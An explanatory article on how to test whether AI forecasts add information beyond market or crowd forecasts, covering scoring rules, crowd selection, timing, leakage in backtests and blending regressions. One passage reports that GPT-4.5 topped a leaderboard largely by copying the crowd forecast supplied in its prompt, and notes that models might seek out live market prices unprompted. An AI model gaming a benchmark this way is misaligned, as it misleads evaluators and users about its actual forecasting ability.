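# Measuring whether AI forecasts add information beyond the human crowd's forecast

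## What it means for a model to add to the crowd's forecast

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can forecast events. For example, it can search the news and estimate the probability that the US Federal Reserve will cut interest rates at its next meeting. People forecast many of the same events by trading in prediction markets or posting probabilities on forecasting websites, and their combined forecast is usually good. Since users already have that forecast, they need to know whether the model's forecast improves it, as well as how accurate the model is.

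In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) start from the interest-rate question. If a market price implies a 70% chance of a cut and a model forecasts 55%, what would show that the model's forecast contains information the price lacks?

The outcome of one meeting won't show whether the model's 55% forecast added information to the market price of 70%. Even if the true chance of a cut is 55%, a cut is more likely than not, and if it comes, 70% will look like the better forecast. The evidence has to come from many questions. Among those priced near 70%, we can compare how often the events happened when the model's forecast was low and when it was high. If about 70% happened in both cases, the model's forecast added nothing to the price. If 60% happened when the forecast was low and 80% when it was high, someone with both numbers can forecast better than someone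 with the price alone.

### Where the crowd's number comes from

A crowd forecast combines many people's judgments into one probability. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a contract trading at $0.30, which corresponds to a probability of about 30%.

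Traders' offers determine the price on the prediction market Polymarket. The first price appears when, for example, one person offers $0.60 for "Yes" and another offers $0.40 for "No", because together they put up the dollar that one of them will collect. The site then normally displays the midpoint between the highest price any buyer offers and the lowest price any seller accepts. If those are $0.34 and $0.40, the displayed price is 37%, and the spread between them is six points. A two-point gap between a model's forecast and the displayed price can therefore be smaller than the spread, and it would be a mistake to read much into it.

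Forecasting platforms don't use trading. Metaculus, one of the best known, asks users for probabilities and publishes the median, giving more weight to recent forecasts.

Atanasov and colleagues say pooling forecasts works because people hold different information and their errors partly cancel out. The errors cancel less when people make the same mistake, which is one place where a model could help. Some crowds are also more accurate than others. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a US government forecasting tournament, gave the most accurate 2% of its forecasters each season the title of superforecaster, and small groups of superforecasters beat much larger ordinary crowds.

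Economists disagree about how literally to read a market price as a belief. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* shows that, under simple assumptions about traders, a price determines only an interval that contains their average belief, with the price at its midpoint. In response, *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* finds that in a broad class of models the price is usually close to the average belief. The dispute matters less here because a researcher can treat the price simply as a number with a track record and test whether the model's number improves on that record.

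### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25 (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*).

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is measured in nats. It is never above 0, and higher is better. The two scores for the interest-rate question are as follows.

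| Forecast | Brier, if a cut comes | Brier, if not | Log score, if a cut comes | Log score, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market price, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| Model, 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.60 | −0.80 |

Both scores are proper, so forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with the chance of rolling a six. Reporting the true 17% earns an average log score of −0.45, and reporting 5% earns −0.54. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't.

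A model's score can be compared with a crowd's only if both answered the same questions, because scores depend on the questions as well as on skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that on events with a 5% base rate, someone who answers 5% every time has an expected Brier score of 0.0475, with no skill at telling one case from another. On coin-flip questions, answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

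Calibration is a different property, which a forecaster has when events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A forecast can easily be calibrated without being useful. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope. One of them does, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it is no help in predicting which one. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to everyone else. This forecast is less well calibrated, because one of the five front-runners wins, which is 20% rather than 10%, but its Brier score is better, at about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

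Current models can also be similarly accurate but differ in calibration. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested eight models on 287 questions and found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate. However, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5.

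A crowd's forecasts can be calibrated and still lack information. For example, events that the crowd gives a 70% chance might happen 70% of the time, but a model may still be able to tell which of them are more likely than others.

### Replacing the crowd or adding to it

Tiwari and colleagues distinguish two quantities that a leaderboard conflates. Replacement advantage is how much more accurate the model's forecast is than the crowd's. Combination value is how much the best combination of the two forecasts improves on the crowd's alone.

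A model that is less accurate than the crowd can still have combination value if its disagreements with the crowd tend to correct the crowd's errors. For example, a model may give probabilities too close to 50% and lack last week's news, but still give lower probabilities than the market on the questions where traders are too optimistic. The model alone would be less accurate than the market, but moving the market price slightly towards the model's forecast would make the price more accurate.

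Tiwari and colleagues found that combining an outside forecast with forecasts from four language models improved its accuracy, even though each model was less accurate on its own. They used 4,974 resolved questions, most of them from markets and forecasting crowds, and the models saw only the question, not the outside forecast. The best model had a Brier score of 0.0946, about 25% worse than the outside forecast's 0.0757. A weighted combination of the outside forecast and all four models scored 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35% over the outside forecast (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). This gain is small, and on a separate set of 1,173 later questions it was similar in size but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

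A model that is less accurate than the market may add nothing to the market's forecast. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, reports a case in which blending the two didn't improve accuracy. The market price alone had a Brier score of 0.176, and the average of four models scored 0.219. An equal blend scored 0.189, and a blend with a 20% weight on the models scored 0.179, still slightly worse than the price alone. A blend's Brier score is a quadratic function of the models' weight, and these scores fit a curve that rises as soon as the weight exceeds zero, so a smaller weight would probably not have helped either.

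Conversely, a model can be more accurate than the crowd's raw number without adding new information about events. Under the definition that Tiwari and colleagues use, such a model still improves on that number, because the best combination may put all its weight on the model. Combination value can therefore never fall below replacement advantage.

A model can score better than the crowd without any information of its own. Suppose events that a crowd puts at 70% actually happen 80% of the time. A model that is given only the crowd's forecast, and changes every 70% to 80%, will have an expected Brier score of 0.16 on those events, which is better than the crowd's 0.17. Anyone with the crowd's past record could have made the same correction. Similarly, if the researcher recorded the crowd forecast ten days ago, a model can beat it by finding today's market price and repeating it.

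So "more accurate but adds nothing" holds only against an up-to-date crowd forecast that the researcher has already corrected for calibration. Tiwari and colleagues make that correction and measure their 3.35% gain against the corrected forecast. Without it, they could have credited the models with some improvement that came from the crowd's own history.

### Reasoning about the world, or an echo

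The distinction matters more now that models score so well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by the summer of 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison requires some extrapolation. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935).

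A model could get a score like that in two ways. It may form its own estimate from evidence about the event, such as a central bank's recent votes or a company's accounts. Or it may derive its forecast from people's stated expectations, without reasoning separately about the event.

A model can score very well by copying the crowd's forecast. ForecastBench supplies a recorded crowd forecast with its market questions, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that submitting that number earns about 81.5 on the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which a constant 50% forecast earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100. Bastani and colleagues found that some models did almost exactly this when their prompt contained the market price. Metaculus hides its community forecast from human forecasters at the start of many tournament questions because copying it would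 earn decent scores.

Even when the prompt omits the market price, human forecasts can reach a model through its training data or a search engine. Paleka and colleagues call this piggybacking on human forecasts. Their example is a question on the prediction market Manifold about whether an AI would win at least bronze at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it, and explaining their bets in public, since May 2023. A later finding that a model "matches the market" on such a question may be circular.

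Accuracy can't distinguish the two explanations, because a score depends only on the probability and the outcome. Two forecasters who submit the same probabilities for the same questions get the same score, even if one studied the evidence and the other copied the numbers.

The study by Wang and colleagues shows how hard such results are to interpret. On 54 questions with a matching Polymarket price, all eight models did worse than the market when they had no access to documents. With access to news and screened web pages, six of the eight scored within about three points of the market on the Brier Index, some above it and some below. The researchers blocked known prediction-market sites, and they suggest that the models gathered the same public information that traders used. That is plausible, but news articles also report what people expect, so the models may have picked up human forecasts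 from them.

In some case studies, the models found decisive evidence, such as a central bank's split vote, and dropped the simple trend they had followed without it. In another, about a film's opening weekend, every box-office forecast in the public record was too high. The models found those forecasts in their searches, followed the consensus, and treated the few more pessimistic views as an unlikely extreme. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each happens.

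A model's forecasts can be close to the experts' on average but differ from them in many individual cases, so closeness on average is not a reliable sign of copying. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), models forecast companies' earnings per share. On average, their forecasts were near the middle of the range of professional analysts' forecasts, but only 41% fell inside the analysts' range for the specific company. Anchoring the models on the analysts' consensus raised that share to about 60% but made the forecasts less accurate.

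A test of added information rules out more than a test of accuracy does, because a model that only copies the current price cannot pass it. But the result doesn't reliably show whether a model copied or reasoned. A model could pass by repeating some other published expectation, such as a poll average that traders had neglected. And a model that reasons carefully from the same news as the traders may arrive at the same number and fail, because its forecast would add nothing for a user who already had the price.

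The researcher therefore has to work in a certain order, first choosing a crowd forecast from the same moment as the model's and controlling what information the model can access. The researcher then tests statistically whether the model's forecast still predicts outcomes once the crowd's is known. If it does, the researcher combines the two forecasts on new questions to measure the practical gain. The questions on which the model and crowd disagree most are worth reading one by one, because any extra information has to come from them and data errors tend to appear there too. The researcher can judge whether the model's forecasts came from reasoning about the event or repeating what people expected only after these steps.

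## Choosing the crowd forecast and controlling what the model sees

Whether a model appears to beat the crowd depends heavily on which crowd the researcher picks. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that sends ten AI agents to research each question and combines their answers. On 76 questions that ForecastBench had taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, the system's Brier score of 0.075 was better than the median of a public survey (0.104) and the crowd forecasts on the source sites (0.096), and about level with the superforecaster median (0.074). But on 1,610 questions from an actively traded prediction market, the system did worse than the market price (0.126 against 0.111).

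### Which crowd to use

Prices in busy real-money markets are probably among the hardest forecasts to improve on, because anyone who spots a mistake can profit by correcting it. That incentive is much weaker in a market with few traders, where the price may reflect one trader's outdated opinion. Alur and colleagues filtered out short-lived, thinly traded markets for this reason. A researcher who keeps them should report results separately by trading volume, since a model could do well overall by improving only on prices in thinly traded markets.

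The design of the market also affects its accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues compared two designs on the same 147 questions. In one, participants traded only with each other, and in the other they traded with an automated dealer that always quoted a price. The market with the automated dealer was more accurate, especially on questions that attracted few traders.

There is only weak evidence that play-money markets such as Manifold are easier to beat than real-money ones. The Good Judgment Project's markets all used play money, and earlier research found play-money prices about as well calibrated as real-money prices. Manifold also publishes its full history of bets, so a researcher can recover the price at any past moment.

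Forecasting platforms aren't clearly easier or harder to beat than markets. Atanasov and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between market prices and combined probability estimates. Forecasters' skill mattered much more. Superforecasters' Brier scores were about 21% lower than those of the larger ordinary crowds.

A public survey is much easier to beat. For *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) recruited 500 people through the survey site Prolific and Facebook advertisements. Each had about an hour to answer 20 questions and explain the answers, or about three minutes per question. A model that beats the median of such a survey may still add no information to a market price.

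The method of averaging can also matter. Across all the ForecastBench questions that people answered, Alur and colleagues found that the public's median forecast scored 0.145 and its mean 0.159. The choice made almost no difference for superforecasters (0.111 and 0.112). A researcher should choose the method before looking at the results, because a poor average makes the crowd easier to beat.

Superforecasters are the most demanding human comparison on ForecastBench, but Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, disputes how well the benchmark represents them. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days in July 2024 and received about eight forecasts per question. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the company would normally use at least 16 people per question, working in teams and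 updating as news arrives. Its *Not So Fast* describes the participants as working largely alone. The complaint about teamwork is somewhat overstated, because participants could read each other's reasoning and discuss the questions during the second half of the exercise. The complaint about updating is stronger, because the superforecasters answered once and never revised their forecasts in later months. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

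The superforecasters had the market price too. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 90 market questions in the human survey and found a recorded crowd forecast attached to every one. One superforecaster wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". The superforecaster median is therefore partly a revision of the market price. A model that adds information to the price might add none to the superforecaster median, because the superforecasters may already have made the same correction.

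The best crowd forecast to use is usually the one the user would rely on if the model didn't exist. For someone who already follows Polymarket, that is the Polymarket price, and beating a public survey is irrelevant. If several good crowd forecasts exist for the same question, the researcher should include all of them, because otherwise a model could pass the test by repeating one the researcher left out.

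### Matching the times

A crowd forecast goes out of date as news arrives, so the researcher needs one from the same moment as the model's forecast. ForecastBench shows how easily the two forecasts can come from different times.

The benchmark releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict. Dataset questions have no crowd forecast from a market or platform, so only the market questions can be used to test whether a model adds information to such a forecast.

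Karger and colleagues draw up each set of questions ten days before the forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people. That day, they also record the current crowd forecast for each market question, called the freeze value. AI teams receive the questions only 24 hours before the deadline. By then the freeze value is typically about ten days old, so a model that can search the news has access to more recent information than the freeze value reflects.

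Dominus measured how much the crowd forecast improved over those ten days. On 3,175 resolved market questions, the freeze value had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the price on the due date had 0.0767, which is 9% better. The gain from adding models in the study by Tiwari and colleagues was only 3.35%. The comparison is rough because the questions are different, but it suggests that a researcher who used the freeze value as the crowd forecast could find an apparent gain larger than any real one, simply because the model forecast later. ForecastBench avoids this problem in its tournament rankings by judging market questions against the price on the due date.

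A test of added information should use only resolved questions. Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench scores each forecast by its distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. This gives a reasonable early estimate of accuracy, but it is circular in a test of added information. A model that correctly disagrees with the crowd scores worse than one that copies it, until the crowd moves toward the first model's forecast or the question resolves.

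The mismatch can also favour the crowd. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) displays AI forecasts from July next to Metaculus forecasts from 11 August, with a warning that the dates differ. A reader who ignored the warning would compare the models with a crowd that had several more weeks of news.

Models without a search tool need a different kind of matching, because their information stops at their training cutoff, the date of their latest training data. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 such models about 208 Manifold questions. The average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, much worse than the 0.098 of the markets' closing prices. But those prices included news from long after the models' training ended, so Douven also looked up the last price before each model's cutoff. Compared with those earlier prices, the models' errors were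 still 1.61 to 2.64 times as large as the market's, with an average of 1.95.

This matching works poorly for models with very late or very early cutoffs. The latest cutoff was August 2025, and 156 of the 208 questions had already resolved by then. On those questions the "last price before the cutoff" is the closing price, and the model may have read the outcome during training, so neither the market nor the model was really forecasting. At very early cutoffs, about 55 of the markets had no bets yet, so Douven substituted the probability that the market's creator had set, which is 50% by default. Leaving out such cases hardly changed the average ratio (1.94). The four models with a September 2024 cutoff probably give the most informative comparison, because only 27 questions had resolved by that date. Their errors were 1.61 to 1.91 times the market's.

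Douven's result is strong evidence that these models, working from memory, couldn't replace the market. Each had a worse Brier score than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% gets. But the comparison doesn't measure whether combining the models' forecasts with the market's would improve on the market's alone.

Douven also suggests why an earlier study, by Schoenegger and colleagues, reached a more favourable result. In that study, the median of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from a crowd of 925 people on 31 questions. The crowd were volunteers who each forecast at a single point in time. Traders in a market return repeatedly, react to each other and respond to news, so their price is harder to match.

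When the model's and the crowd's forecasts can't be taken at the same time, taking the crowd's slightly later is safer than taking it slightly earlier. If the model still adds information to a crowd forecast taken an hour after its own, fresher news can't be the reason. The later crowd forecast does make the test a little harder to pass, which matters most when news is breaking quickly.

### When the model has the crowd's forecast

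Even when the forecast times match, the model can still use the crowd's forecast as an input, most directly if the prompt includes it. ForecastBench's two main leaderboards differ in this respect. On the Baseline leaderboard, models answer a standard prompt without tools or the crowd forecast. On the Tournament leaderboard, teams can use search, extra training or combinations of models, and the organisers supply the freeze value with each market question. According to Dominus, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to retire the Baseline leaderboard.

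In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released that February, ranked first among language models on the Tournament leaderboard's market questions, ahead of several newer models. Bastani and colleagues found that it was mostly copying the freeze values in its prompts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those values. It submitted the exact freeze value on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the freeze value was half a percentage point.

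The exact matches are stronger evidence of copying than the correlation, because two independent forecasters would rarely choose the same percentage on a fifth of the questions. The correlation of 0.994 shows how little the model could have added, since a linear function of the freeze value accounts for almost 99% of the variation in GPT-4.5's forecasts.

Bastani and colleagues point out that a model could exploit the crowd more effectively by looking up the current price than by copying the freeze value. Good Judgment suspects that some entrants do this, but offers no direct evidence. Dominus explains that it is hard to check because outside teams don't publish their prompts, and a forecast close to the current price could come from the freeze value, a live price or independent research that reached the same answer. Bastani and colleagues also expect that more capable models could start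 to search for market prices without being told to.

Alur and colleagues separated the effect of the market price from the effect of search by running their forecaster on the 76 ForecastBench market questions with and without each. The Brier scores were as follows.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Without the market price | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| With the market price | 0.103 | 0.075 |

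The market price alone scored 0.096. A model given the price but no search forecast better than it did with neither, but its adjustments left the forecast less accurate than the price itself. With search but no price, the system beat the price, and with both it did better still.

Giving the model the market price closed about 42% of the gap between forecasting without search and forecasting with it. Alur and colleagues think this helps explain why some earlier studies found that search didn't improve forecasts. The price already reflects much of the news, so a model that has it gains less from reading articles.

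The system's headline score of 0.075, level with the superforecasters, comes from the version that had the market price. The score of 0.085 from the version without the price is more useful for testing added information, because combining a forecast with the market price may help less if the forecast already incorporates that price.

I would be cautious about even that number.

The sample has only 76 questions. The price also appears to be the freeze value, while the agents could search for news up to 21 July 2024, when the forecasts were due. Some of the difference between 0.096 and 0.085 could therefore come from newer information. In Dominus's larger sample, a price ten days newer improved the Brier score by 0.0076, which is a large part of the 0.011 difference here.

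### What blocking market websites misses

In the runs without the price, Alur and colleagues stopped the agents from visiting the websites of the largest prediction markets. This precaution, like the similar block in the study by Wang and colleagues, removes only the most obvious source of human forecasts. The agents could still find smaller markets, bookmakers' odds, or a news article that mentions what Polymarket traders think. They could also find forecasts from outside betting markets, such as a survey of economists before a central bank meeting or a pollster's estimate of who will win an election.

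In one of the report's own examples, a search about the share price of the fashion company Tapestry returned an answer that mentioned analysts' forecasts of around $91.82. A model that used that number would be repeating people's expectations, even though no prediction market was involved. Blocking websites also can't remove forecasts that the model read during training.

A researcher could go further and delete every passage that contains odds or expert forecasts, but this would often remove relevant facts too. An article about an interest-rate decision, for example, usually includes what investors expect, often in the same sentence as those facts. Removing the whole article would put the model at an unfair disadvantage.

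How strictly to hide the crowd forecast from the model depends on the purpose of the test. To test whether the model's forecast is useful to someone who has the market price, the researcher doesn't need to hide the price from the model, as long as the crowd forecast used for comparison is at least as recent as any price the model could have found. To test whether the model reasons independently, the researcher needs stricter filters and a full record of what the model read. That record lets the researcher check whether the model still adds information on questions where its searches returned no human forecast. It also helps to run the same model on matched prompts with and without the price.

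The strictest approach gives the model only the question. Li, Li and Cong (2026) did this with 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* On the later questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, slightly better than the 0.216 or so from always forecasting the average frequency of "Yes". The study doesn't include the market prices, as the researchers acknowledge, so it can't show whether the models' forecasts contained any information that traders lacked.

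### Leakage in tests on past questions

Many studies use questions that have already resolved, to avoid waiting months for results. In such a test, called a backtest, the researcher picks a past date, tries to limit the model to information from before it, and compares the forecasts with the known outcomes. The main danger is leakage, where the model has access to information from after that date.

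Leakage is especially harmful in a test of added information because it can make the model depart from the crowd and turn out to be right, which is the same pattern that real added information produces. If a leaked outcome moves the forecast from 50% to near certainty in the correct direction on one question in a hundred, the average Brier score improves by about 0.0025, which is as large as the entire gain in the study by Tiwari and colleagues.

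Alur and colleagues found that later information leaked into their system even though they had told the search service to return only material from before the forecast date, because some web pages change after publication. A search about Tapestry with a cutoff of 21 July 2024 returned the share price from July 2025, because the page contained a live price display. A search about the chess player Arjun Erigaisi with the same cutoff returned the current version of a Wikipedia page, which mentioned that his rating had passed 2800 in December 2024.

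To find such cases, the researchers used a language model to flag suspicious search results, then checked 502 search traces by hand. They found 25 leaks. The model had flagged 16 of them, along with 65 clean traces, and missed the other 9. From this audit, the researchers estimate that about 1.65% of all search results leaked. That may be a little low, because 9 of the 421 traces the model had not flagged (2.1%) contained leaks, although the two percentages may not count the same units.

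Even a small share of leaky search results can affect many questions, since each forecast draws on many results. If a forecast used 20 results and each had an independent 1.65% chance of leaking, there would be a 28% chance of at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower the share of forecasts with a leak, and many leaks won't reveal the answer.

The researchers then tested how much leakage could have changed their score on ForecastBench, which was 0.1159 for a version of the system without its final adjustments. Removing everything the language model had flagged gave 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question that had five or more flags gave 0.1166. These changes are too small to explain the gap between the system and ordinary models. But the larger change, 0.0007, is more than a quarter of the 0.0025 improvement in the study by Tiwari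 and colleagues, so leakage on this scale would matter when measuring an effect that small. Neither test accounts for leaks the language model missed.

The amount of leakage also depends on the model. When Alur and colleagues tried OpenAI's open-weight model OSS-120b in their system, 17% of its news queries leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions. Its Brier score was 0.108, better than the market's 0.111, but the researchers rejected the result as illusory. Without the audit, it could have been mistaken for evidence that a fairly small model had outperformed a busy prediction market.

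Paleka and colleagues describe several kinds of leakage that are harder to find in a search record. In one, the choice of questions reveals the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 collects only questions that have already resolved, including whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is 2025 can infer that the answer is "No". In one well-known set of forecasting questions, at least 3.8% had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary, and in another at least 10% had. Researchers can avoid this problem by using only questions for which either answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

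Questions that a researcher writes afterwards from news reports have a related weakness, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance. Even simple classifiers could guess more than 80% of the answers in that question set correctly.

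Search engines can also leak information through their rankings. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology appeared prominently. Even if every page is correctly dated, the selection can still reflect what became important later. Deleting pages that reveal the outcome doesn't fully solve the problem. An earlier version of a deleted page might have contained evidence that would have misled the model, so removing the page can make the model look better than it was. Safer options include an archive of pages saved at the time and a simpler search method that doesn't depend on later data.

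Training cutoffs aren't reliable boundaries either. Developers publish them to tell users when a model's knowledge may be out of date, and some models know about later events. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release date. Researchers need to apply the buffer to each model separately. Li and colleagues used a single buffer for four Claude models, excluding questions that resolved in the first half of 2025 and treating those from 30 June 2025 onwards as new to all four. But by the cutoffs listed in their paper, three of the four had training data from after that date, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it ran to January 2026.

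### Forecasting live

The most reliable way to prevent leakage is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments both do this. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions in FutureEval. The summer comparison with professionals that Wilson reported was also live, and unlike ForecastBench, it doesn't need to extrapolate.

Alur and colleagues added a small live test to their backtests, running the system every night for a week in August 2025 on a sample of 250 open markets. By 26 August, 64 markets had closed, and the system's Brier score on them was 0.100, compared with 0.111 for the market price. The system's lower score is encouraging, but as the researchers say, 64 markets are too few to distinguish the two. Markets that close within days are also unusual, so the result may not carry over to longer forecasts. *AI forecasting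 in 2026*, a review of recent claims about AI forecasters, accordingly treats the system's parity with superforecasters as a backtest result, though it judges the report more careful than others.

For markets that were still open, the researchers measured how close the system's forecasts were to the market price. Forecasts made with search were closer than those made without it. This is some evidence that search helps, but it can't show that the forecasts add information to the price, because a forecaster that copied the price would get a perfect score.

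Live forecasting doesn't prevent a model from copying the crowd, and may make copying easier, because the model can read current prices and commentary online just before it answers. Live forecasting is also slow. ForecastBench waits 50 days before ranking a new model on the Tournament leaderboard, and questions about next year take far longer to resolve, by which time developers may have replaced the model. A sensible compromise is to develop the method on past questions and then confirm the main result on live ones, with the analysis fixed in advance.

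### What to record for each forecast

Many of the problems above are easy to correct if the researcher kept good records and nearly impossible to correct if not. For each forecast, these are the details worth saving:

- The exact wording of the question, the rules for settling it, the deadline, and the date on which it actually resolved. In a backtest, also note whether either answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.
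- The source of the crowd forecast, including whether people traded with real money, how many took part, how much they traded, and how the site calculated the number. For a market, save the best buying and selling prices as well.
- The crowd forecast at the moment of the model's forecast, with a time stamp. If the prompt contained an older number, such as a freeze value, save that separately.
- The time of the model's last search and the time at which it submitted its answer.
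- The precise version of the model, its release date and its stated training cutoff.
- The full prompt, including any hidden instructions that set the date or describe recent events.
- Every search query and the complete text that came back, along with the list of blocked websites. Links aren't enough, because pages change.
- Any human forecast of the event in that text, and any sign of the outcome.
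- Every probability that the model produced, before and after averaging or adjustment.
- Failures to answer. In its original design, ForecastBench filled gaps in market questions with the crowd forecast from the due date, and leaving such entries in the data would make a model look more like the crowd than it was.
- Whether the model or its operator had traded in the market or posted forecasts on the platform, since the crowd forecast may then already include the model's.

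## Testing the model's forecast once the crowd's is known

If the records are complete, each resolved question has a crowd forecast g, a model forecast f, and an outcome y, coded 0 or 1. These are enough to test whether the model's forecast corrects the crowd's errors when the two forecasts differ.

### The gain from the best blend

Tiwari and colleagues derive combination value from two differences. The model's disagreement with the crowd is d = f − g, where f is the model's forecast and g is the crowd's. The crowd's error is e = g − y, where y is the outcome. A blend moves the crowd's forecast some fraction λ of the way towards the model's, which gives g + λd.

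The blend's error is e + λd, so its Brier score is

E[(e + λd)²] = E[e²] + 2λE[de] + λ²E[d²]

where E means the average over questions. The first term is the crowd's own Brier score. The last term is the cost of moving away from the crowd, and it can't be negative. Moving towards the model therefore pays only if E[de] is negative, so that d and e tend to have opposite signs. The expression is a quadratic in λ with its lowest point at

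λ = −E[de] / E[d²]

and at that weight the Brier score is lower than the crowd's by

(E[de])² / E[d²]

which is the combination value.

Suppose a crowd forecasts 70% on every question, and 70% of the events happen. A model forecasts 45% on half of the questions and 95% on the other half.

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd forecast | 70% | 70% |
| Model's forecast | 45% | 95% |
| Share of events that happen | 60% | 80% |
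| Disagreement, d | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Crowd's average error, e | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Blend with weight 0.4 | 60% | 80% |

The crowd's Brier score is 0.21 and the model's is 0.2225, so the model forecasts worse than the crowd. But E[de] is −0.025 and E[d²] is 0.0625, so the best weight on the model is 0.4, which improves the crowd's score by 0.01, to 0.20. The blend forecasts 60% and 80%, the rates at which the events happen.

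The weight doesn't have to be exact. In this example, any weight between 0 and 0.8 beats the crowd, and an equal blend scores 0.2006. The direction of the model's disagreements with the crowd matters much more. If the model had assigned its 45% and 95% at random, it would have disagreed just as much, but E[de] would be zero and no blend would beat the crowd.

A standard decomposition of the Brier score shows where the gain comes from. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses it to analyse AI agents that forecast Polymarket questions. The score equals the uncertainty of the events, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for separating likely events from unlikely ones. For the model above, that is 0.21 + 0.0225 − 0.01. The model's forecasts separate the questions usefully but are too far apart, and the resulting penalty is larger than the credit. The blend keeps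 the credit of 0.01 and removes the penalty.

Blending the model's forecast with the crowd's should help, even though their errors have a correlation of 0.86. The formula for the best weight implies that blending helps as long as this correlation is lower than the ratio of the crowd's root-mean-square error to the model's, which is 0.97 here. The errors are correlated mainly because both forecasts miss in the same direction whenever an event surprises everyone. Two forecasters who face the same outcomes will nearly always have highly correlated errors, so a high correlation alone is weak evidence about whether one adds to the other.

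### The encompassing regression

The blend above forces the two weights to add up to one. A regression can estimate them separately. It usually works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at a probability of 50%, 0.85 at 70% and 2.94 at 95%:

log-odds of the event = a + b × (crowd's log-odds) + c × (model's log-odds)

The researcher estimates a, b and c by logistic regression on resolved questions. Log-odds keep the combined forecast between 0 and 1, and they make the step from 1% to 3% much larger than the step from 50% to 52%. But a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so the researcher must set a limit in advance. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, which also builds forecasting systems, limits probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Tiwari and colleagues use a limit of one in a million.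 A model that answers 0% gets log-odds of −6.9 under the first limit and −13.8 under the second, so a few such answers can strongly affect the result.

The main patterns are as follows.

| Coefficients | Usual reading |
|---|---|
| a near 0, b near 1, c near 0 | The crowd forecast is calibrated and the model adds nothing. |
| a far from 0 or b far from 1, c near 0 | The crowd forecast needs recalibrating, but the model adds nothing. |
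| b and c both positive | Each forecast has information that the other lacks. |
| b near 0, c positive | The model's forecast already contains whatever is useful in the crowd's. |
| c negative | The model may be out of date, or may be acting as a correction to the crowd's calibration. |

In the worked example, c is 0.31. The regression can't estimate b separately from the constant a there, because the crowd always forecasts 70% and so its log-odds never change. Real crowds' forecasts vary, so the problem doesn't arise in such an extreme form.

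The coefficients b and c need not add up to 1. If two forecasters start from even odds and then see independent evidence, the correct combined log-odds are the sum of theirs, so both coefficients should be 1. If both forecasts are noise, both coefficients should be 0.

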